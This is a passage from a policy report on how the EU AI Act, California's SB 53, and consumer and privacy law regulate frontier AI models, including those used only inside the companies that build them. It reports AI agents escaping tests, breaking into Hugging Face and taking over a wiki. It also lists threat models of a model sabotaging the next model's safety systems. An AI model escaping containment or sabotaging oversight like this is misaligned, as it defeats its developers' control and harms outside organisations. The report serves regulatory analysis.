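Despite these problems, computing power has a big advantage as a trigger because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it, according to Hannes Snellman's *Recital 112*. A regulator can therefore hear about a model before anyone is able to test it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend thresholds on similar grounds, as a first filter for deciding where regulators should look, but they don't think computing power alone should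 determine which precautions a company takes. The EU mostly takes this approach, since crossing the 10^25 threshold leads to an assessment rather than a fixed set of safeguards.

### Four duties and a voluntary code

A developer in the top tier has four further duties, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an online copy of the legal text:

- **Evaluate.** It must test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and document the results.
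- **Mitigate.** It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use.
- **Report.** It must tell the Commission's AI Office about serious incidents and possible remedies.
- **Secure.** It must protect the model, and the buildings and machines that hold it, against attack.

The law doesn't specify which dangers to test for or how low a risk has to be. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the code's safety chapter over nine months. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets the law's duties in another way.

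Signatories have to write a safety framework, put it into practice and keep it up to date. They must always consider four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

For each risk, the company estimates likelihood and severity and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company keeps adding safeguards and reassessing the risk until it is. For example, a company might find that its model gives novices useful advice about growing a virus. It could train the model to refuse, add a filter for biological questions, and then have biologists try to get past both.

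The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also often requires signatories to use precautions that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This is stricter than SB 53, which sets no minimum for the precautions in a company's framework. But the state of the art is relative to what other developers do, so a company can meet the standard with a safeguard that fails if no developer knows how to stop determined users from getting around a model's refusals.

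The first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign and said "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Anthropic is on the European Commission's list of signatories, but the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are not. These absences matter because Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released powerful models that anyone can download, and a developer can't add safeguards to copies people already have.

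### What remains of product-safety law

The general-purpose tier sits in the same law as the older levels, but it works quite differently.

| | High-risk systems | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Intended use | Capability |
| Check before sale | Conformity assessment | The developer's own risk assessment |
| Detailed rules | European technical standards | Code of Practice |
| Main enforcer | National authorities | AI Office |
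| Removal from the market | Possible | Possible |

A conformity assessment is a formal check that a product meets every legal requirement, after which the seller can attach the CE mark found on toys and kettles. The EU requires one for high-risk AI systems but not for general-purpose models. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because sellers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, usually do the assessment themselves. Outside bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed outside approval, such as many medical devices.

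Companies were meant to rely largely on technical standards to comply with the rules for both high-risk AI and general-purpose models. If a company follows an official European standard, the law presumes that it has met the matching requirement. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the high-risk rules. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026. By then, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It treats the Code as a practical substitute, although signing the Code doesn't create the same legal presumption.

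The EU replaced market surveillance, in which national inspectors check products on sale, with a single regulator for the models themselves. This makes sense because there are few frontier developers, and 27 countries could hardly each hire enough people able to examine frontier models. The EU kept the power to order a recall, but recalls work less well for models than for physical products. A company can cut off European customers in minutes if the model runs on its own computers, but it can't retrieve copies that people have downloaded. Withdrawing a model from Europe also wouldn't protect Europeans from a virus that someone made with it elsewhere.

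By the standard set out at the start of this report, the systemic-risk tier is therefore mostly a new tool, despite its old name, so we can learn little about how well it will work from Europe's long experience with unsafe toys.

### Four months of enforcement

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to its guidance, it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and uses its formal powers only when these aren't enough. It can then demand information, impose fines, require a company to reduce a risk, or restrict or recall a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises a further regulation, which took effect on 10 August and sets out how companies must give evaluators access to a model and how the Commission can bring a case that may end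 in a fine.

The AI Office quickly used the first of these powers. On 24 August it sent formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those in the top tier (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler, who represents such developers, calls the change from the earlier, very cooperative approach noticeable.

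In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could in extreme cases recall models, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. On 9 October the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

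Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), which relays the Euronews report without confirming it, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, has confirmed that requests went to leading developers but has not named them. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's research exemption covers the tests.

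A request for information is a modest step, and the Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone or restricted a model under these powers. It also has few people to use them. In July the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

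Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organise an open letter urging active enforcement, wants the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years", and warned against neglecting biological risks just because there have been no visible warnings. That advice suits an agency of this size, but following it would mean less attention for smaller developers whose efficient models may be nearly as capable.

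### The half that is late

Most high-risk duties were supposed to begin on the same day as the Commission's new powers. The EU postponed these duties, partly because of the missing standards, through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), published on 24 July, nine days before the deadline. Rules for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months late. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028, a year late.

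The delay doesn't satisfy people who think the high-risk rules are too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. If Raposo is right that the requirements are excessive, companies will have the same complaint in 2027, and legislators may face pressure to delay again.

The Omnibus did add one protection against a present harm. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

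For now, the Act's newer rules, which cover general-purpose models, are stronger in practice than its older risk tiers. They are in force, and the one office that runs them has started asking questions. The risk tiers have more detailed requirements in the law itself, but nobody can enforce those for hiring and credit scoring yet, even though legislators designed the Act around such uses.

The newer half may be fragile, though. Much of its detail is in a voluntary code, and no court has tested how far the duties reach. It also faces political risk because most of the leading developers are American. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened a "very big price". The first large fine for a frontier developer would probably bring a similar response.

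### Did the new tier cost people their rights?

Some critics suspect that attention to powerful models came at the expense of people already harmed by ordinary AI. The final negotiations in December 2023 give this some support. Negotiators spent much of the first session, which lasted 22 hours, on general-purpose models, then turned to police use of face recognition. Parliament had wanted a complete ban on live face recognition in public places but accepted exceptions for the police.

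But national governments had agreed on broad police exceptions in December 2022, well before the argument about foundation models became heated, so they would probably have insisted on those exceptions anyway. The delay to the high-risk rules isn't good evidence of a trade either, since the standards bodies were already missing deadlines in early 2025 and weren't working on standards for general-purpose models.

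The complaint is stronger when applied to what the new tier covers. A 2025 draft of the Code made it optional for companies to consider several risks to fundamental rights, including large-scale discrimination. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this narrowed what they had agreed. The final version requires companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to rights, but only the four named risks must be assessed for every model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four, so the AI Office could still press companies on rights.

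Even generous enforcement of the tier would not address much ordinary discrimination, because a hiring program can be biased without containing a frontier model. If such a program rejects someone in Paris next spring, that person can still use discrimination and privacy law, but not the AI Act's high-risk rules.

### Plans that companies write for themselves

Other critics think the tier is too weak to prevent a catastrophe. Kierans and colleagues object that companies disclose so little about how they develop AI that outsiders can't verify claims about safety. That leaves the checking mostly to the companies, which have competitive reasons to hurry, or to evaluators they hire to test a finished product. Kierans and colleagues would like developers to document their safety decisions throughout development, including the trade-offs they accept, and to have outsiders audit how they make those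 decisions.

The Code has the same weakness at its most important step, where the developer decides what level of risk is acceptable. For example, a company could accept a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a million deaths because the event is so unlikely.

European regulators have a power that California's regulators lack. If an evaluation gives the European Commission serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk, even if the developer has followed its own framework. To use this power, the AI Office would need to examine the model closely enough to defend its judgment against the developer, perhaps in court.

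## Do the tools apply before a model is released?

The European Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but it may have no power over a model that the developer never sells. Most AI laws resemble product-safety law, in which duties begin when a company sells a product or uses it on someone. That timing works for hiring software, which can't screen out applicants until an employer uses it.

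A frontier model could contribute to a catastrophe without ever reaching a customer:

- Thieves could copy its weights while the developer is still training it.
- An employee could ask a version without safeguards for help with a weapon.
- A model that writes code for its developer could hide flaws in the next model's safety systems.
- A model could escape during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

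### More freedom and fewer witnesses

Companies often give unreleased models more freedom than released ones. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that frontier companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Staff may also let an internal model read private code, change experiments and start training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do.

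Internal models are often more capable than public ones. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. He also cites a METR estimate from early 2026 that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

Outsiders know much less about unreleased models than about released ones. Users complain about a released chatbot, researchers test it and journalists write about it. An internal model gets no such attention, so a regulator may not know there is anything to ask about.

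### Europe's research exclusions

Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model, including training, before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes AI that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, such as a model used only to study proteins.

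The EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, part of the explanatory preamble, says that a developer's duties begin once it places a general-purpose model on the market. They don't apply to a model that the developer uses only for internal processes, provided that these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect anyone's rights. But the recital says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accordingly denies them this exemption.

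That doesn't settle the matter for frontier models, because a recital only helps to interpret a law and can't create a duty by itself. The Act applies to companies that place AI *systems* on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose *models* it mentions only placing them on the market. A developer could therefore argue that the Act doesn't apply to a model it keeps for its own staff.

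Pistillo gives a good reply to this argument. Companies rarely use a model on its own. They usually build it into a system, such as a coding agent, and the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into such a system. An in-house coding agent could therefore bring its underlying model under the Act. Pistillo still calls this an open question, and the words "in the Union" leave a gap, because a Californian company might stay outside the Act by keeping both the agent and its output away from European staff.

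It is also unclear what counts as scientific research. Pistillo compares the AI Act with the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from work to develop a product. By analogy, Article 2(6) might exempt a model trained to deceive people so that researchers can study deception, but not one that helps to build a company's next product. The comparison is limited because the chemicals law restricts scientific research to less than one tonne of a substance a year, which has no obvious equivalent in AI, and because some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous.

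### When the duties reach back into training

Once a developer places a model on the market, its duties also cover the model's development. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training, which gives a model its general abilities. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks from the start of that run.

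The guidelines also treat everything a developer later makes from that run as the same model. If OpenAI's unreleased prototype came from the same run as a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that the duties applied to both. If the prototype came from a separate run, OpenAI could argue that the July test was pre-market testing under Article 2(8).

Whether the rules cover a dangerous test could therefore depend on which training run produced the model, even though that has little to do with the danger. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

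### California's quarterly summaries

SB 53 is clearer because it explicitly mentions internal use. Large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their frontier models. These summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses, according to the text on the state emergency office's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The summaries are confidential, although an earlier draft of the bill would have made companies publish the assessments.

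The word "any" matters because a company that hasn't assessed the risk has nothing to summarise. Kwon and Casper add that SB 53 requires a review before a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but doesn't define "extensively". The state also receives summaries instead of the test data behind them.

Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. A summary sent at the end of June could have mentioned it, but only if OpenAI had first decided that the activity was relevant to catastrophic risk.

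### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed duties before training began. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The table compares it with the law California passed a year later.

| Stage | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Secure the model, write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down fully | Whatever the company's framework promises |
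| Before internal use | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm, unless the use is only for training or testing | Follow the company's own review process before extensive use |
| Every year | Independent audit, from 2026 | The company reviews its own framework |
| After an incident | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days |

Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in a risky setting. That objection is reasonable for a law about hiring software, but it applies poorly to dangers that arise before anyone outside the company uses a model. Eight members of Congress from California had also opposed the bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical".

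Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. He is probably right. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested, and it had no exception for tests. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have argued that an attack with limited damage didn't increase that risk.

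SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack even if the bill had covered it. A shutdown switch only helps once someone knows to use it, and OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents were responsible. The audits and the safety protocol were more promising, because an auditor might have noticed before the test that agents could reach the internet.

### OpenAI's request

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI also wanted stronger security throughout development, so that models couldn't get around a company's internal controls.

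The monitoring proposal fits the attack on Hugging Face so closely that it could miss other dangers. It might not cover agents taking over a disused wiki, as OpenAI's agents did in the spring, if the wiki held nothing confidential. It also wouldn't cover an employee who asked a model for help with a biological weapon.

Some critics questioned OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that expensive requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But legislators could limit the duty to large developers, as they did with SB 53's heaviest requirements. Nathan Calvin of Encode mocked parts of OpenAI's announcement but still welcomed the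 request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is new to policymakers, so it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI.

The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and legislators don't appear to have adopted it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has promised a package of bills that could still include it.

### Pauses that companies chose

Companies also slowed some of their own work in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller work continued.

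OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to improve security and alignment.

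These decisions show that developers can interrupt work on an unreleased model without shutting down their products. Because the decisions were voluntary, each company chose what to stop, for how long, and what it had to fix before restarting. Anthropic acted without waiting for an incident, but a competitor could carry on training in the meantime. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web thought that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and asked whether xAI would ever do so voluntarily. A legal requirement could apply to all of these companies.

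### Laboratories, drug trials and reactors

Other dangerous fields have rules that apply long before anyone can buy a product. In the United States, laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections, and the FBI screens the people who have access to them. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from an insider, a scientist at an Army laboratory who died before he could be tried.

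These laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release beyond their containment barriers, even if nobody falls ill. This rule is a working precedent for requiring AI developers to report any escape, whatever the damage.

Drug regulators control how quickly a company exposes people to a new drug. Before the first human trial, an American company sends the Food and Drug Administration its plan and the results of laboratory and animal tests. The agency has 30 days to object, and it can halt the trial later. The first trials typically involve 20 to 100 people, and later ones may involve thousands. An AI developer could likewise start with a few closely watched agents before running hundreds together. The 30-day limit is also worth copying, because it stops an agency from blocking research by failing to reply.

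Nuclear companies need a licence to build a reactor and to run it, and Kwon and Casper note that government inspectors work at the site with real-time access to monitoring data. Even a university research reactor needs a licence, so calling the work research doesn't exempt it. An inspector based at a frontier developer could find out about an internal model that the company had not reported.

A full licensing system like the one for nuclear reactors would be harder to copy. Nuclear inspectors know which temperatures and pressures are dangerous, but nobody knows the equivalent measurements for a frontier model. A reactor's design also changes slowly, whereas staff can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time. Kwon and Casper doubt that any single checkpoint could capture the combined risk.

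The start of a large pre-training run is still a useful checkpoint, because developers have to plan it in advance and few companies can afford one. Nobody can test the model before it is trained, so a licence at that stage would have to depend on the developer's security, monitoring and plans for stopping. Later checks would have to cover the model's abilities.

### Burden, secrecy and skill

Rules for the development stage could slow research that makes AI safer. Researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave, or remove its safeguards, to find out how dangerous it could be. If they needed permission for each experiment, they would find fewer problems. Biosafety rules are a model for compromise because they require stricter precautions for more dangerous germs. An AI law could similarly exempt small models and require isolation and monitoring for experiments on the most capable ones.

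Secrecy is a harder problem. Training plans are trade secrets, and a government file on the weaknesses of unreleased models would attract spies. But confidentiality rules can be too strict. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use. An office in Illinois could receive a warning that matters to national security and be unable to pass it to anyone who could act on it.

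Arnold and Llerena also think states will often lack the expertise and resources to deal with such dangers, and expect the federal government to take the lead. Congress has given it few tools to do so. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let officials demand a model's code, data and weights, but Kwon and Casper found that its enforcement provisions apply only to systems a company releases externally.

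Regulators could begin with checks that don't require much knowledge of frontier models. They could test whether a company has secured its weights, whether anyone monitors its agents' activity, and whether test environments meant to be closed are closed. An ordinary network engineer could have found the mistaken internet connection behind Anthropic's three incidents before the tests began.

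## Can privacy and consumer-protection law make frontier AI safer?

Some laws much older than frontier AI already apply to a company's internal tests. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's public nuisance law and its unfair competition law, which covers many kinds of dishonest or harmful business conduct. Neither law requires a product release or a minimum number of deaths. SB 53, which California wrote for frontier models, didn't require OpenAI to report the attack.

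Legislators designed consumer-protection law mainly for problems like false advertising, and privacy law for the misuse of personal data. Authorities in the United States and Europe have used both against frontier developers. They have often demanded information, but there are few documented changes in how developers build or test frontier models.

### False promises and unfair practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Every state has a similar law.

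A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to mislead. SB 53's ban on misleading statements is more lenient, because it excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

A practice can be unfair even if the company told the truth. The FTC must show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

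| | A broken safety framework | A dangerous test |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The company promised certain safety checks before release but skipped them | The company said it isolated and closely watched its tests, but it didn't |
| Unfairness | Skipping the checks made serious injury to the public likely | The test was likely to injure outsiders, whatever the company had said about it |

California's complaint makes both kinds of argument about the July test. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were strictly controlled while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable".

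Deception cases need a clear promise. An investigator can disprove "we test every model for help with biological weapons", but not "we take safety seriously". OpenAI answered the Midas Project's complaint partly by calling its own framework ambiguous, and a similar defence could work in a deception case. The promise also has to matter to consumers. A hospital that gives an AI agent access to its network would care whether the developer can control its agents, but someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may never have thought about it.

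The ban on unfair practices is more promising for rare disasters, because an unlikely injury can count if it is severe enough. In 1984 the FTC ruled on International Harvester tractors that could spray hot fuel at a driver who opened the fuel cap. The FTC knew of about a dozen serious injuries from about 1.3 million tractors, but it still found that the company had acted unfairly by not warning farmers properly.

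Consumer-protection law can also hold a company responsible when other people misuse its product. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's case against Neovi, whose website let fraudsters create cheques on other people's bank accounts. The court found Neovi responsible for an unfair practice even though others committed the fraud and many victims had never used the website.

But the FTC could count actual victims in both cases. For a mass-casualty attack that has never happened, it would have to rely on near misses and experts' judgment. The developer could reply that millions of people benefit from its model every day.

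### What a court order can add

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. It can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, that requires better practices and regular outside assessments, and it can seek fines if the company breaks the order. Some orders also require companies to delete models. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent.

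An order like this could subject a frontier developer to the independent checks that SB 53 lacks, but outside assessors can miss a great deal. Facebook had been under an FTC privacy order since 2012, and its assessor reported in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were effective. A year later, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

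An FTC order also has to be precise. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonable" data-security programme, because it didn't specify what that meant. An order to test AI models "safely" could fail for the same reason. An order that required a developer to disconnect test environments from the internet, record every agent's actions and keep a working shutdown switch would be easier to enforce.

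### What the FTC has asked for

In July 2023, three years before the attack on Hugging Face, the FTC sent OpenAI a demand for information. According to a summary by the law firm FKKS, the demand concentrated on advertising, privacy and false statements about real people. The FTC also asked how OpenAI assessed risks before releasing a model, and how it defended against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads. The FTC apparently never brought a case. Regulators can therefore use a consumer investigation to ask about safety testing, but there is no sign that this one changed OpenAI's testing.

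In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The orders were part of a study without a specific law-enforcement purpose. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson expects to publish the results in 2027 and says such studies usually take about five years, according to MLex (2026).

OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT that month. But it had announced them on 2 September, a week after the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued it and nine days before the FTC's study began, so the lawsuit is a more likely cause than the study. The controls may protect some teenagers, but they don't address weapons or loss of control. The study might reduce catastrophic risk indirectly, if the FTC's staff learn how these companies test their products and use that knowledge in later investigations.

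The FTC's 2026 investigation concerns frontier models more directly. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that it began before OpenAI disclosed the July attack. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Investigators can use such documents to compare what a company told customers with what its safety staff knew.

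On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

There is no public evidence that either company has changed its conduct because of the investigation. In a New York Post interview relayed by 杨 in *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度，官员称不会妨碍AI主导地位*, a senior FTC official said at the end of September that existing law was sufficient, but that the agency was not yet asking companies to stop or change anything. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. But companies that sell shares to the public must disclose possible risks, so this warning doesn't show that Anthropic has changed anything.

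OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after the model did badly in safety tests. The decision matters for catastrophic risk, but there is little basis for crediting the FTC. Walker gives the test results as the reason, and OpenAI announced the cancellation two days before the FTC publicly confirmed its investigation.

### California's agreement with OpenAI

California has had more influence on how OpenAI manages safety, but through charity law. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, and state attorneys general supervise how charities use their assets. When OpenAI wanted to restructure its business in 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, negotiated for more than a year and won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized", according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement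 on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

The agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico article. The committee can stop a release. OpenAI's nonprofit also had to appoint another director who was not on the business's board. In September 2026 it chose Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, says the appointment met the requirement but that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

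These changes are documented and bear directly on catastrophic risk, but they didn't prevent the July attack, nine months after the agreement. A prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, so the power to stop a release would not have helped. The agreement would also be hard to repeat with other developers. Bonta could bargain because OpenAI needed his cooperation, and most frontier developers are not controlled by a charity.

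### The state investigations of 2026

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. According to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the subpoena sought details of the security of the company's models and the risks they pose. The November lawsuit seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

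OpenAI objects that Bonta is singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. These steps could reduce catastrophic risk. But OpenAI took them before the lawsuit and after an embarrassing public failure, so it is hard to tell how much the state's investigation contributed. The court has not yet ordered any of the changes that California is seeking.

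Florida sought the most drastic remedy in a lawsuit that its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed against OpenAI on 1 June, before the attack. The complaint has ten counts and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Many of its allegations concern present harms. For example, EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* describes claims that children had become addicted to ChatGPT and that users had lost critical thinking skills.

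On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing its technology. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, mentions the request alongside a private suit filed the next day. The court doesn't appear to have granted the injunction. An injunction would change OpenAI's conduct, but a single state judge would have to decide whether to halt one frontier developer while its competitors continued.

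Other states are relying on consumer law too. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August to find out whether the company had broken the state's consumer-protection law by having poor safeguards. OpenAI promised to share a technical report with the relevant authorities, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). On 14 October a group of attorneys general sued the company, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

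Work on present harms may also have prepared California for the larger case. In February Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme, while his office investigated xAI over sexual images made without people's consent (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). Nine months later his office filed a detailed complaint about how OpenAI tests its agents. This is some evidence of the indirect benefit that supporters of such tools hope for, though the evidence would be stronger if the same staff had worked on both cases.

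### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, showed in 2023 how quickly an authority can act. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, told people too little about the collection and didn't check users' ages. A bug had also recently shown some users other people's chat titles and payment details.

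The service returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published more about its use of personal data, given Europeans a form to object to training on their data, and started asking Italian users to confirm their age. The suspension therefore had documented effects within a month, but they all concerned privacy and children, and the model remained as capable of helping with a cyberattack as before.

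In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and told it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was almost 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

One advantage of privacy law over the EU AI Act is that its duties begin when a company collects personal data, long before it releases a model. In June 2024, Meta postponed training on Europeans' public posts after Ireland's privacy regulator asked it to. That August, X agreed to stop using certain European posts to train its Grok chatbot. Regulators had interrupted model training years before the voluntary pauses of 2026.

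Privacy regulators have acted against AI companies over whose data the companies used, without considering how dangerous the models might become. A developer could follow every privacy rule and still train a model that helps someone make a virus, since the useful facts in a virology paper are not personal data. Privacy orders also can't remove copies of a model that people have already downloaded. When Italy's Garante acted against DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, the model was already available for download around the world.

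### Deleting the evidence of misuse

Privacy duties can make some catastrophic risks harder to detect. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and often lets people have their data deleted. A person planning a biological attack might ask a chatbot in January how to grow a virus and in June how to spread it. Each question could look like ordinary research. A company that deletes conversations after 30 days would no longer have the first question when the person asked the second.

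Privacy and safety conflict only partly, because the GDPR allows a company to keep data for a legitimate purpose if this is necessary and proportionate. Preventing a mass-casualty attack is a strong reason to keep it. Anthropic's policy lets it keep conversations that its systems flag for breaking its rules for up to two years, and the associated safety scores for up to seven. That helps only if the systems flag the first conversation. If a user asks an innocent-looking question in January, the company may have deleted it by the time another question in June reveals its purpose.

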